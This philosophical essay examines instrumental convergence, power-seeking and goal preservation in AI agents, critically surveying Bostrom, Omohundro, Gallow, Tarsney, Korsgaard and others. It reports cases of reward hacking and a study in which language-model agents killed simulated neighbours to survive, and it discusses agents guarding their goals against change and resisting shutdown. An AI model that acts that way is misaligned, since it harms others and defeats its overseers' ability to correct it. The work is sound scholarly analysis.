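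The main objection is that people often meet resistance without seeking it. Huddleston is very short-sighted and leaves his glasses in the same place every night so that he can find them in the morning. He doesn't hope that the coffee machine will be broken so that he can enjoy the challenge of repairing it, but he does turn up the resistance when he uses a rowing machine.

Katsafanas replies that watching a sitcom on the couch involves a little resistance, since one has to sit up, pay attention and ignore other desires. But Leffler (2016), in *The Foundations of Agency*, finds it more natural to say that resistance is in the viewer's way. The reply also makes the aim too easy to achieve. If watching a sitcom counts, a compassionate person can achieve the aim without giving up her compassion, and Robertson argues that Katsafanas has not shown why she has more reason to seek greater resistance.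 The will to power may explain why people climb mountains, but it does not seem to be part of every action.

### After the goal is secure

The will to power differs from the power that Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to seek. Their agents want resources and abilities in order to achieve something else, and would prefer to meet no resistance. Huddleston mentions an omnipotent being that immediately gets whatever it wishes for. It has as much power as possible in Bostrom's sense, but none in Katsafanas's sense because it has nothing to overcome.

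Suppose a probe wants only the first trillion digits of pi, and another machine offers it a complete and reliable list. If the probe wants power only as a means, it will accept the list. It may then use spare resources to check and guard the digits, as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its count. But if it could be certain that the digits were correct and safe, its goal would give it no reason to do anything more, including gathering more power or resisting being switched off.

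A probe with a Nietzschean drive to calculate might refuse the list, because accepting it would leave nothing to work out. If it did finish the trillion digits, it would look for a harder calculation. Katsafanas says that agents seek only resistance that suits the activity, so the probe would not have to damage its own processors to make the work harder. But it would need a new difficult task after each one it finished, and it might need more energy each time.

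Katsafanas's argument gives no reason to think that the original probe is like this. He argues from human motivation, and the probe wants digits and has no desire for difficulty. He could reply that the probe therefore does not really act, but that is hard to believe of a machine that crosses space and plans how to take a planet's energy. Huddleston imagines economists spraying the air with a potion that makes everyone try to maximise the satisfaction of their own preferences in everything they do. These people would have lost the will to power, if they ever had it, but they would still be acting. Likewise, engineers who give a machine a single goal can produce an agent that has never had the will to power.

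If the engineers did make the probe seek resistance to overcome, the weaker inhabitants would still be in danger. Defeating them would be too easy to interest the probe, but it might need their energy for its next calculation, and its will to power would give it no reason to leave that energy alone. Inhabitants as strong as the probe might be worse off because of this aim. A probe that wanted power only as a means would trade with them whenever trade brought in more energy than fighting, but one that enjoyed overcoming rivals might prefer to fight.

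## Whether agents pursue what would be useful to them

Thorstad disputes the inference in Bostrom's thesis from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. The prediction that the probe will take the planet's energy relies on this inference. It seems natural because more energy would let the probe compute more digits of pi.

An agent with several goals can pass up something very useful because getting it would damage something else the agent cares about. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

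The fear that machines will bring about a catastrophe depends on the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue resources or power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Most people want some money, few would seriously hurt others to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would find the idea of ruling the world unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

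### Goals that go wrong in training

One argument for the stronger claim is that designers will give machines the wrong goals by accident. This already happens on a small scale. One program earned rewards for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were later plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

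Thorstad accepts these examples but doubts they show that machines will have goals wrong enough to cause a catastrophe. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also have the wrong goals, but nobody would need to worry about it. A catastrophe would require a machine that cared far too little about what happens to humanity, or so much about something else that the gains outweighed any harm to us. The programs that hid from the tomatoes and hoarded the keys were also very simple, and Thorstad expects systems that learn from a wide range of human writing to understand better what people want.

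He tests this on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can try out drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would consider doing this. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but answers to questions are weak evidence of how a system will act. In the survival tests described below, the same model killed its neighbour in five trials out of six.

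Thorstad also objects to arguments that count possible goals, such as the theorem that most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards favour staying switched on. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to the options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but he would be no more likely to have become one. Training does not assign a machine's values at random either, though how often training goes badly wrong remains an open question.

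Dividing shutdown among three warehouses changed the result of the counting argument, and Thorstad extends the point with a case he calls Dreamland. Designers replace shutdown with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and that it can never leave. By the counting argument, most agents should now choose to go there, which would make them easy to keep safe. A defender could reply that a clever agent would treat such similar states as one, but then we can no longer infer much about what it will choose from the number of states.

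### What random desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He supposes that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires and should treat them as a random draw. His model gives each possible outcome a number for how well it satisfies the agent. We expect the same number for every outcome. Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and learning one tells us nothing about the others. Outcomes include what the agent does, so it might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to gather energy.

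In a one-off decision between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Gathering resources therefore has an even chance of beating any particular alternative. The best option has to beat all the alternatives, so no option can have more than an even chance of being the best. Gallow also proves that if there are *n* options, each has a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> of being the agent's choice. This minimum is 25 percent with three options and 12.5 percent with four.

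Within these limits, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. An option's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and averages tend to be less extreme than the numbers being averaged. An option whose outcome is certain is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst available. To calculate the size of the effect, Gallow assumes that the utilities of all outcomes come from the same bell-shaped distribution. If σ is the standard deviation for a single outcome, the standard deviation for an option's expected utility is σ multiplied by the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This equals σ when the outcome is certain and about 0.71σ for a coin toss between two outcomes.

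Suppose an agent can choose one certain outcome or either of two separate coin tosses. The certain outcome is best about 37 percent of the time, and each coin toss is best about 32 percent of the time. In Gallow's own illustration with three options, the probabilities are 38, 33 and 29 percent. These differences are modest and do not clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. Self-improvement, for example, could leave more to chance, because an agent that improves its own mind may find it harder to foresee what it will do next.

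A second bias favours options that allow more choices later, because the best outcome is probably among the many that those options leave open, as in the shutdown calculation. For instance, if an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game, it will probably wait on the first day.

The same reasoning favours keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will lead it to take the first prize. Gallow allows that the agent may care about the change itself as well as the prize, so it has three outcomes to compare: keeping its desires and taking the first prize, keeping them and taking the second, or changing them and taking the first. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, each is best a third of the time, so the agent keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. Gallow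 considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But, as Gallow points out elsewhere, an agent that does not want its desires changed need not want to go on having them, because an agent that dies has not changed its desires.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives a round, it gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices than the safe option does, so an agent with random desires will probably play. The example shows that the option with more choices can also be the more dangerous one, but it depends on a safe option that leaves nothing further to decide. In most situations, an agent that stays alive has more choices ahead of it than one that dies.

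Gallow's assumption that the numbers are independent raises a larger problem. A set of desires drawn in this way has no pattern, so it might rank a world with a thousand digits of pi near the top and a world with a thousand and one near the bottom. The probe's goal ranks similar worlds similarly, and energy is useful to it because more energy reliably leads to a better world by that ranking. Gallow's model rules out this reliability by assumption, so resources lose most of their appeal. His results count against predicting resource gathering from complete ignorance of an agent's goals, but they count less against Omohundro, whose examples are ordinary goals such as winning chess games.

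Gallow also has a simpler objection that applies to ordinary goals. If an agent wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would keep you waiting. Some people have replied that a superintelligence could gather resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires. We can make that assumption about the probe, because the cost of collecting energy is the digits it could have computed in the meantime, but we cannot make it about an agent whose desires are unknown.

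### Comparing options without knowing the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that agents tend to seek power. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, and he models our ignorance of their goals by picking their ranking of final outcomes at random from all possible rankings. He concludes that power is a convergent goal, but that this may be of little use in predicting what an agent will do.

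Suppose a probe can stop at one of two depots, which are alike except that the larger stocks everything the smaller does and more. The larger depot is at least as good for any goal. But suppose one depot has only fuel, which would let the probe travel further, and the other has only processors, which would let it calculate faster. Which depot gives the probe more power then depends on its goal. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options, so in many situations a general tendency to seek power does not predict which option an agent will take.

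The prediction is more informative for an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Being able to bring about any outcome it liked would be the best possible position for the agent, so we can see the attraction without knowing its goal. In the version of the probe's story with weaker inhabitants, the probe can come close to total control of the planet, but in the version with equals, it has to choose between options such as stronger defences and better trading relations, and its goal matters more to the choice. During a long competition between agents of similar strength, few would ever be in the position where Tarsney's result is most informative.

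Tarsney's agents compare options by the outcomes they can still reach, whatever they have done in the past. They would therefore value stolen and purchased energy equally if both led to the same outcomes. Someone who refuses to rob a bank does not think like this, unless we count "rich after a robbery" and "rich after honest work" as different outcomes. An agent that respected others could also turn down an option that Tarsney's measure ranks higher. Tarsney thinks it is still unclear how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of machines, and he does not claim that we can judge from the measure alone how dangerous they will be.

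### What it takes to promote a goal

Even the claim that resources would be useful is less clear than it looks. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, sets out Bostrom's argument as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.
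3. So a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources, almost whatever its goals.

Sharadin accepts the principle that agents have a reason to do what promotes their goals. If you want to stay dry, you have a reason to put up your umbrella, unless it is full of holes, because then putting it up would not promote your goal. He questions Bostrom's claim about extreme amounts of resources, which depends on what "promotes" means. Some philosophers say an action promotes a goal by making the goal more likely to be achieved, and others say it does so by fitting the goal in some suitable way. Sharadin argues that neither account supports Bostrom's claim.

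The account based on probability could cause trouble because it needs something to compare the action with. Suppose the probe wants a trillion digits of pi and already has enough energy to compute them. Gathering the energy of a whole galaxy first would make success more likely than doing nothing would, but it might make success less likely than starting the calculation now, since a long expedition could go wrong.

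Sharadin notes that Bostrom's form of argument has a more hopeful history. Kant, Rawls and Korsgaard appealed to reasons that people have whatever their particular goals, and used them to support helping others, just institutions and respect for humanity. Other philosophers use the same idea to explain why everyone has a reason to believe what the evidence supports. The need for an account of promotion is awkward for some of these arguments too, and most awkward for Bostrom's when the amounts of resources are extreme. The more modest claim that the probe has some reason to take energy it could easily collect and use seems to hold on any sensible account. But an agent can have some reason to do something and better reasons not to, as Thorstad's attitude to bank robbery shows.

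### The timing problem

Goal-content integrity held up better under Gallow's analysis than the other items on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to keep their goals. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She never failed to achieve the goal while she had it, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

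Someone who objects that Ronya had no good reason to change her mind is criticizing her choice of ends, but Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on agents being good at choosing means. Southan and colleagues claim only that an agent that drops its goal does not thereby violate the instrumental principle. They do not predict that machines will drop their goals, or deny that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

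A critic replied with a variation on one of their cases. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. When she decides whether to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue. Pressing it is a necessary means to that end, so she is irrational at that moment if she doesn't.

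Southan and colleagues anticipated this sort of objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to ensure that she will lack something she needs, such as by throwing away her brushes. They make an exception when the thing she needs is the goal itself, because by the time the wall is left unpainted, painting it is no longer her goal. The critic answers that the principle is about taking means, and someone can fail to take the means before the project has failed. If Marian threw away her brushes on the first day, she would already be open to criticism that day.

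The critic's reply is convincing if Marian's aim is for the wall to be blue, regardless of what she wants tomorrow. But her aim might instead be to do what she wants at each moment. Defenders of Bostrom drew this distinction with an agent that currently wants paperclips and can take one of two actions. Both produce ten paperclips now, but the second also makes the agent want cakes instead. If the agent cares about the total number of paperclips in the future, it will avoid the second action. If it looks only at the next step, it has no reason to prefer either action. If it judges each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment, it may welcome a goal that is easier to satisfy.

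Southan rejects the suggestion that the argument works only for short-sighted agents. He holds that a far-sighted agent can foresee that it will not achieve its present goal, but regard this as irrelevant because it will no longer have that goal. Another defender replies that an agent so unconcerned about the outcome hardly has a goal at all, since having a goal normally includes wanting to achieve it. Southan identifies the question of what it is to have a goal as the best place to challenge the argument.

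The instrumental principle, then, leads to goal-content integrity only if we also assume that the agent judges the future by its present goal. Omohundro builds this assumption into his example of the chess robot that refuses to value checkers. The assumption is plausible for many agents. Southan agrees that machines might have self-protecting preferences, perhaps because humans have them and designers do not know how to build useful machines without them. But that reason depends on facts about people and engineering, and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would also cover minds quite unlike ours.

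Korsgaard's account supplies at most part of the missing assumption. She thinks an agent needs principles that last beyond the present occasion, and if Ronya dropped her goals whenever she felt like it, she would be close to the heap of impulses Korsgaard describes. But Korsgaard also lets agents revise their principles when they find good reason to. Her argument could count against giving up pi on a whim, but it would not support guarding that goal against every possible change.

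### A survival test for language models

Experiments can show whether existing machines behave as if they had these drives. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each controlled an agent in a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares, and the agent could see only the squares nearby. It used two units of energy to move and one to stay put. It gained 50 units when it reached an energy source, and it died when its energy ran out. It could also give energy to others, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to the agents but did not tell them to survive.

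In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami started two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. They then repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. Sometimes the way was safe, and sometimes it led through poison, which they warned the agent would soon kill it.

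Masumori and Ikegami report percentages, but their averages and measures of spread exactly fit six trials per condition, so the table gives their main results as numbers of trials out of six.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Went for treasure, safe route | Went for treasure, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
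| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Three of the models killed, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave its neighbour some of the little energy it had. Masumori and Ikegami connect aggression with larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami also say the game sentence had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash from the one in their table.

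With so few trials, chance could account for some of the differences. If the game sentence had no effect on GPT-4o, a gap as large as five attacks against one would still appear about 8 percent of the time. The evidence for the poison's effect is stronger, because three models went from six out of six trials to two out of six. GPT-4o in particular kept stopping or turning back at the edge. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so these results are a poor guide to how current systems would behave.

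Masumori and Ikegami also mention reports of AI systems resisting shutdown, which raise the same question about causes.

### Reasoning, imitation or wording

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, distinguishes two ways a machine could come to protect itself or gather resources. Its designers may have given it an end that it cannot achieve without doing so, or the behaviour may be a by-product of its training, its users' instructions and its surroundings, without helping it achieve that end. Omohundro's argument concerns machines that protect themselves because their goal requires it. The behaviour in the survival tests could instead come from imitating human writing or from how the researchers worded the task.

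Means-end reasoning is the weakest explanation of the results. The agents in the starvation test had no assigned goal that survival could serve. They did reason about means, and one attacker told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But that agent treated survival as the end, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would try to survive so that it could play more chess.

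The treasure test did include a goal, and the result is almost the reverse of what Omohundro's argument implies. If the only way to the treasure leads through poison, an agent that cares only about the treasure should take the risk, since it will certainly fail otherwise. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. The models that turned back protected themselves instead of continuing toward the treasure. They may have turned back to look for another route. If not, they seem to have cared about staying alive for its own sake, or acted as a person would.

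Masumori and Ikegami favour imitation as the explanation. People write constantly about avoiding danger and finding what they need, and a model that learns to predict their writing may pick up the same habits. This would explain why GPT-4o-mini, in a version of the simulation with plentiful energy and no fighting, kept producing offspring although nobody had asked it to. Reproducing used a lot of energy and did nothing to keep the parent alive, but having children is a normal part of the lives people write about. But imitation could explain almost any result. People also write about sacrificing themselves for others, so it could explain Haiku's generosity as easily as GPT-4o's violence.

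The wording of the task probably helped determine which human behaviour the models imitated. The instructions warned the agents that they could "die", and a sample prompt listed an agent's parent, its descendants and the number of steps it had survived, then asked for its "thoughts and feelings". A story might introduce a living character in this way. Replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" made little difference in preliminary tests, but the game sentence may have mattered more for GPT-4o because it changed the kind of situation the model seemed to be in.

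Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's restraint in the game shows that its earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct. But energy is just as useful for staying alive in a game, so an agent that firmly wanted to survive would have had the same reason to attack. A model that was working out how a character in its situation would act could easily change its behaviour after reading one sentence.

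A better experiment would vary the goal and the wording separately. Researchers could give the same model some goals that survival helps and others that it hinders, and describe the end of a run either as death or as the close of a session. If the model is reasoning about means, its behaviour should depend on whether survival helps its goal. If it is imitating people, it should try harder to survive when the description sounds like a human struggle, even when survival is useless for its task.

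Of the three explanations, imitation prompted by wording is the most likely on present evidence. The neighbour would die whichever explanation is right. Imitation would also give the models' behaviour an indirect evolutionary origin. Natural selection gave humans a strong concern for their own survival, humans wrote the text, and the models learned from it. The models could then show a drive that selection produced in us without having gone through that selection themselves or worked out that survival serves any goal of theirs.

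## Agents that lack or violate the constitutive aims

An agent may fail to pursue what would be useful to it, and may also fail to meet a constitutive standard. The probe that computes pi takes effective means to its end and gives no weight to the inhabitants whose energy it needs. If such a machine can exist and work well, the inhabitants cannot rely on Korsgaard's account to predict what it will do. A Kantian can argue that nothing could follow the instrumental principle alone, deny that the probe is an agent, or say that it is an agent that acts badly.

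### Taking means and nothing else

Most philosophers agree that practical reason requires us to take the means to our ends (the instrumental principle), but they disagree about whether it requires anything more. Korsgaard (1997) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that it must, because we could not be required to take means unless we were also required to have certain ends. She therefore rejects as incoherent the familiar view that the instrumental principle is the only requirement of practical reason.

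Korsgaard assumes that people must be able to break a principle of reason. In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), she gives the example of a woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar because she thinks it is vodka. The woman is wrong about the facts, but her will is not irrational. To be irrational about means, she would have to know what her end required and still not do it. Some philosophers think this never happens, because people who fail to take the means either do not really want the end or have miscalculated. But then "you ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would not be advice, only a prediction that you would go if you understood what the visit would do for you.

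A person can fail to pursue an end only if the end he has set himself can differ from what he actually does. Suppose a man resolves to get a bad tooth treated but stays at home because he is afraid of the drill. If his end is whatever he wants most at the time, staying at home was an excellent means to it. He has failed only if treatment was still his end while he stayed at home. Korsgaard thinks this requires him to regard treatment as worth pursuing even when he wants something else more. He cannot derive this from the instrumental principle, which does not cover what ends to have, so he needs another principle.

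This is a good argument that willing an end involves more than wanting it, but it does not show that the other principle has to be a moral one. The man may think that his teeth matter more than his fear, and the probe may treat digits of pi as worth computing whatever else happens, without either having to think about anyone else.

Even the claim that willing an end involves approving of it may be too strong. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) thinks that restricting the instrumental principle to ends an agent endorses fits badly with other things we believe about instrumental rationality. For example, a man who sends abusive letters, and disapproves of himself for it, is still inept if he knows they need stamps and doesn't buy any. Wallace describes a "moralizing tendency" in the way we think about means and ends. The restriction is appealing because nobody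 has to take the means to something she merely happens to desire.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) separates what people ought to do from what would make their attitudes fit together. In its example, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will start one. If what we ought to do depends on what is valuable, he ought not to press it, but his beliefs and intentions fit together perfectly when he decides to press it. The entry also mentions the view that fitting means to ends is only a standard of proper functioning, which gives nobody a reason to meet it. On that view, if the probe never collected energy that it knew it needed, it would be malfunctioning like a clock that loses an hour a day, whether or not pi is worth computing.

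Korsgaard's argument concerns the authority of the instrumental principle, but a system can follow the principle without taking any view on its authority. Bostrom had already noted that a system can fall short of such standards and still be very powerful. He even allows for a mind so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it still steers the world towards some goal. Korsgaard could deny that such a mind wills anything, but that would not make it any less able to collect energy.

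Korsgaard's argument does expose a mistake about agents with several desires. Suppose an addict wants heroin and also wants to keep his job. Some philosophers and economists say that practical reason is only about means, and also that it requires him to maximise the overall satisfaction of his desires. Korsgaard points out that these claims conflict, because maximum overall satisfaction is a further end that he may not have. One could reply that he doesn't "really" want the heroin, but she finds it hilarious to suppose that people really want only what is good for them. By the same reasoning, Omohundro's agents have more than the instrumental principle, since their utility functions determine how much of one thing to give up for another. Designers or natural selection can supply such a ranking, but that doesn't show that the ranking is right, and it need not give any weight to other agents'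 freedom.

### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also doubt that a powerful agent could be skilled at means and nothing else. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity as having two premises, that machines may become far more intelligent than people and escape our control, and that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise involves general intelligence like our own, only more of it, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion does not follow.

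AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is better than any human player, and it threatens nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro's chess machine becomes dangerous when it takes into account facts beyond the board, such as its need for electricity and its opponents' weaknesses. People who play chess can look beyond the board too. An adult may let a child win because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, or may stop playing to deal with something more important.

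Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think so far beyond its task would not also question its goal. They imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that, if the usual argument were right, could think that it will not win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They find it arbitrary that this machine could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

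Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, answers that the machine could have all these thoughts and might even write better papers on ethics than any human. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, knowing what it morally ought to do gives it no motive to do it. It could also consider changing its goal, but would see that this would probably lead to fewer paperclips. On this reading, both premises can use "intelligence" in the general sense, so the argument no longer depends on an ambiguity.

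Dung's answer assumes that the machine judges a change of goal by its present goal, which Southan and colleagues showed to be an extra assumption. It also assumes that nothing can motivate a machine unless it contributes to a goal the machine already has. Korsgaard would deny this of reflective agents, since people sometimes ask whether a goal is worth having without asking what they would gain by giving it up. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic biological ones, such as eating and breathing, which we do not revise. That seems wrong, because it would make a hunger striker's concern for justice a means of getting food.

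His other reply is better. Most leading AI systems learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get more of a reward that its designers defined. A program can become very good at collecting almost any reward, including a foolish one. In one video game, a program scored points by going round in circles indefinitely instead of playing as its designers had intended. Here the skill and the goal have separate sources. Dung leaves open whether the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need could also come from training on almost any reward. If they could not, very capable machines would have a narrower range of goals than Bostrom supposes.

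Olle Häggström describes another way intelligence might lead to morality. Suppose that objective moral truths exist, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such truths exist, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation.

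Dung replies that the link between moral judgement and motivation is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Philosophers who accept the link can admit that some ethics professors give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it, and say that these professors are not sincerely making moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a machine that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung observes is not reassuring.

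### Agents and shmagents

A Kantian can treat the word "agent" in the same way and say that the probe does not count as one because it does not aim to act on principles that everyone could share. Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) asks why anyone should care about counting as an agent. Enoch imagined a shmagent, a being that is very like an agent but lacks the supposed constitutive aim. Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) explains the objection with an invented game called shmess, which is almost the same as chess. The rules of chess determine how a chess player may move, but they do not give her a reason to play chess rather than shmess. Similarly, even if every agent must aim at following the moral law, someone can ask why she should be an agent rather than a shmagent.

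According to Leffler, Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, playing chess and playing shmess are both things that agents do, so someone who gives up one game for the other is still an agent. Second, if you wonder whether to go on being an agent, you are already exercising your agency. You could stop being an agent by killing yourself, but you could not decide to do so without acting. Raising Enoch's question from outside agency is therefore self-defeating. Someone who raises it from inside is asking what an agent has reason to do, and constitutivists can try to answer that.

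Others have argued that the question makes no sense when asked from outside agency. Enoch attributes to Velleman the idea that it is incomplete, like asking whether a tree is taller without saying what it is taller than. Leffler is not sure that Velleman holds this view, and the question seems intelligible. Silverstein defends constitutivism differently, arguing that only agents can need reasons for action because only agents can act. A shmagent that asked for a reason to become an agent would therefore be asking for something that could not apply to it.

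Enoch objects that inescapability is not enough, because being unable to help doing something does not show that you should do it. For example, a man who cannot stop humming does not thereby have a reason to hum. Enoch adds that the sceptic need not be a real person with a position to defend. If she contradicts herself in asking why she should be an agent, she may be a hypocrite, but her question still needs an answer. Ferrero replies that inescapability is meant to show that nobody can object to the standards of agency from outside, not to explain why those standards have authority. A constitutivist can explain the authority in some other way. Korsgaard, for instance, emphasises that we constantly face choices and have to act.

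Leffler accepts this defence but revives the objection with Martians, intelligent and well-informed beings who have never been agents in Korsgaard's sense. Their behaviour comes from beliefs and desires in the way that followers of Hume describe. They have no maxims and do not ask whether everyone could act as they do. A Martian can still notice that a route will be painful, weigh this against what it would gain at the other end, and decide to stay where it is. The pain seems to give the Martian a reason to stay, and the worse the pain would be, the stronger the reason. Yet on Korsgaard's theory the Martian has no reasons, because it is not an agent.

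Such a being could ask whether to become an agent without defeating itself, since it really is outside agency. Silverstein could insist that the Martian has no reasons for action. Leffler replies that we can imagine more and more sophisticated Martians until it seems arbitrary to deny them reasons. He concludes that constitutivism explains at most some reasons, and is therefore probably not the right explanation even of ours. A constitutivist can answer that the norms of agency might apply to agents in the way that French tax laws apply to people who live in France, even if nobody has a reason to live there. This may be enough to defend the norms' authority over agents, but the norms would still not constrain Martians who lived near us.

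Michael Smith's theory avoids the problem of the Martians because it explains everyone's reasons by what an ideal agent would want, and a Martian can have an ideal counterpart too. Leffler replies that Smith has not shown why we should listen only to ideal advisors and not to "shmideal" ones, who are slightly less than ideal. The ideal knife may be perfectly sharp, but you don't need one that sharp to cut bread. Similarly, an advisor who prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara and carbonara to lasagne has incoherent preferences, but if they like Bolognese better than all three, the incoherence doesn't change which dish they recommend. If Smith's ideal version of the probe wanted to help the inhabitants and a slightly less coherent version did not, Smith would still have to explain why the probe should follow the first.

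### Is the probe a shmagent?

Whether the probe is a shmagent depends on which aim we take to be constitutive of agency. If that aim is to take the means to one's ends, the probe has it and is a full agent. But the probe does not desire self-understanding for its own sake, as Velleman's agents do, or aim at principles that all rational beings could share. By those standards it is a shmagent, much like a Martian with a single desire. A constitutivist who builds more into agency can derive more from it, but her theory may then exclude a larger number of capable machines.

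Unlike the sceptic in this debate, the probe has no interest in asking why it should be an agent, because asking would not get it more digits. Ferrero's argument shows that a sceptic who asks this question defeats herself, so the argument does not apply to the probe.

The probe and the Martians are imaginary, and a being we can describe may still be very hard to build or very unlikely to evolve. Leffler mentions that human psychology might prevent people from becoming Martians even if they wanted to. If so, Korsgaard's account might be a fair description of people, but we could infer little from it about machines, which have a different psychology. The success of programs that pursue foolish rewards also suggests that skill does not require maxims.

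### How an agent can act badly

If the probe does count as an agent, its conduct raises an older problem for Kantians. Kant held that a free will is the same as a will under moral laws. As Pauer-Studer explains, this makes wrongdoing hard to understand. If the moral law is part of what makes someone an agent, a person who treats others cruelly seems to be losing her agency. And if a free will is a moral will, it is unclear how anyone could freely choose to be cruel.

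Korsgaard answers the first difficulty by saying that bad actions are defective actions. They unify the agent badly, but they are still actions because unity comes in degrees. Pauer-Studer finds this a strange description of people who do evil with careful planning and reflection, since they may be very well unified, as the probe is.

Korsgaard says people can freely choose to act badly by letting someone else's will govern theirs or by adopting the wrong law. Her examples of wrong laws come from Plato, who described souls that live by honour, by prudence, by doing whatever they feel like, or by a single obsession. The probe would be of the last kind. Pauer-Studer objects that this account undermines Korsgaard's argument for morality, which relies on the claim that the categorical imperative is the law of a free will. If a free will can live by a law of honour instead, that claim is false.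 Korsgaard might reply that a will can be subject to one law while following another, just as a careless builder is still subject to the standard that a house should give shelter. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that someone can be free and well organised without following the moral law.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the example of an ideal Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. He resists his impulses when they conflict with the code, and he endorses the code when he thinks about it. Korsgaard accepts that his obligations to the Mafia are real. She thinks that if he reflected further he would see the value of his own humanity and give up the code, but she concedes that this depends on "how much of the light of reflection is on". Pauer-Studer replies that the authority of morality cannot depend on how much a gangster thinks.

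Korsgaard's answer at least suggests that agents who reflect more will tend to move towards respect for others. Human beings do sometimes change their goals after reflection, as Müller and Cannon emphasise. But if Dung is right about motivation, the probe has no reason to reflect on whether pi is worth computing. If it expected reflection to weaken its commitment to computing pi, it would have a reason to avoid reflecting.

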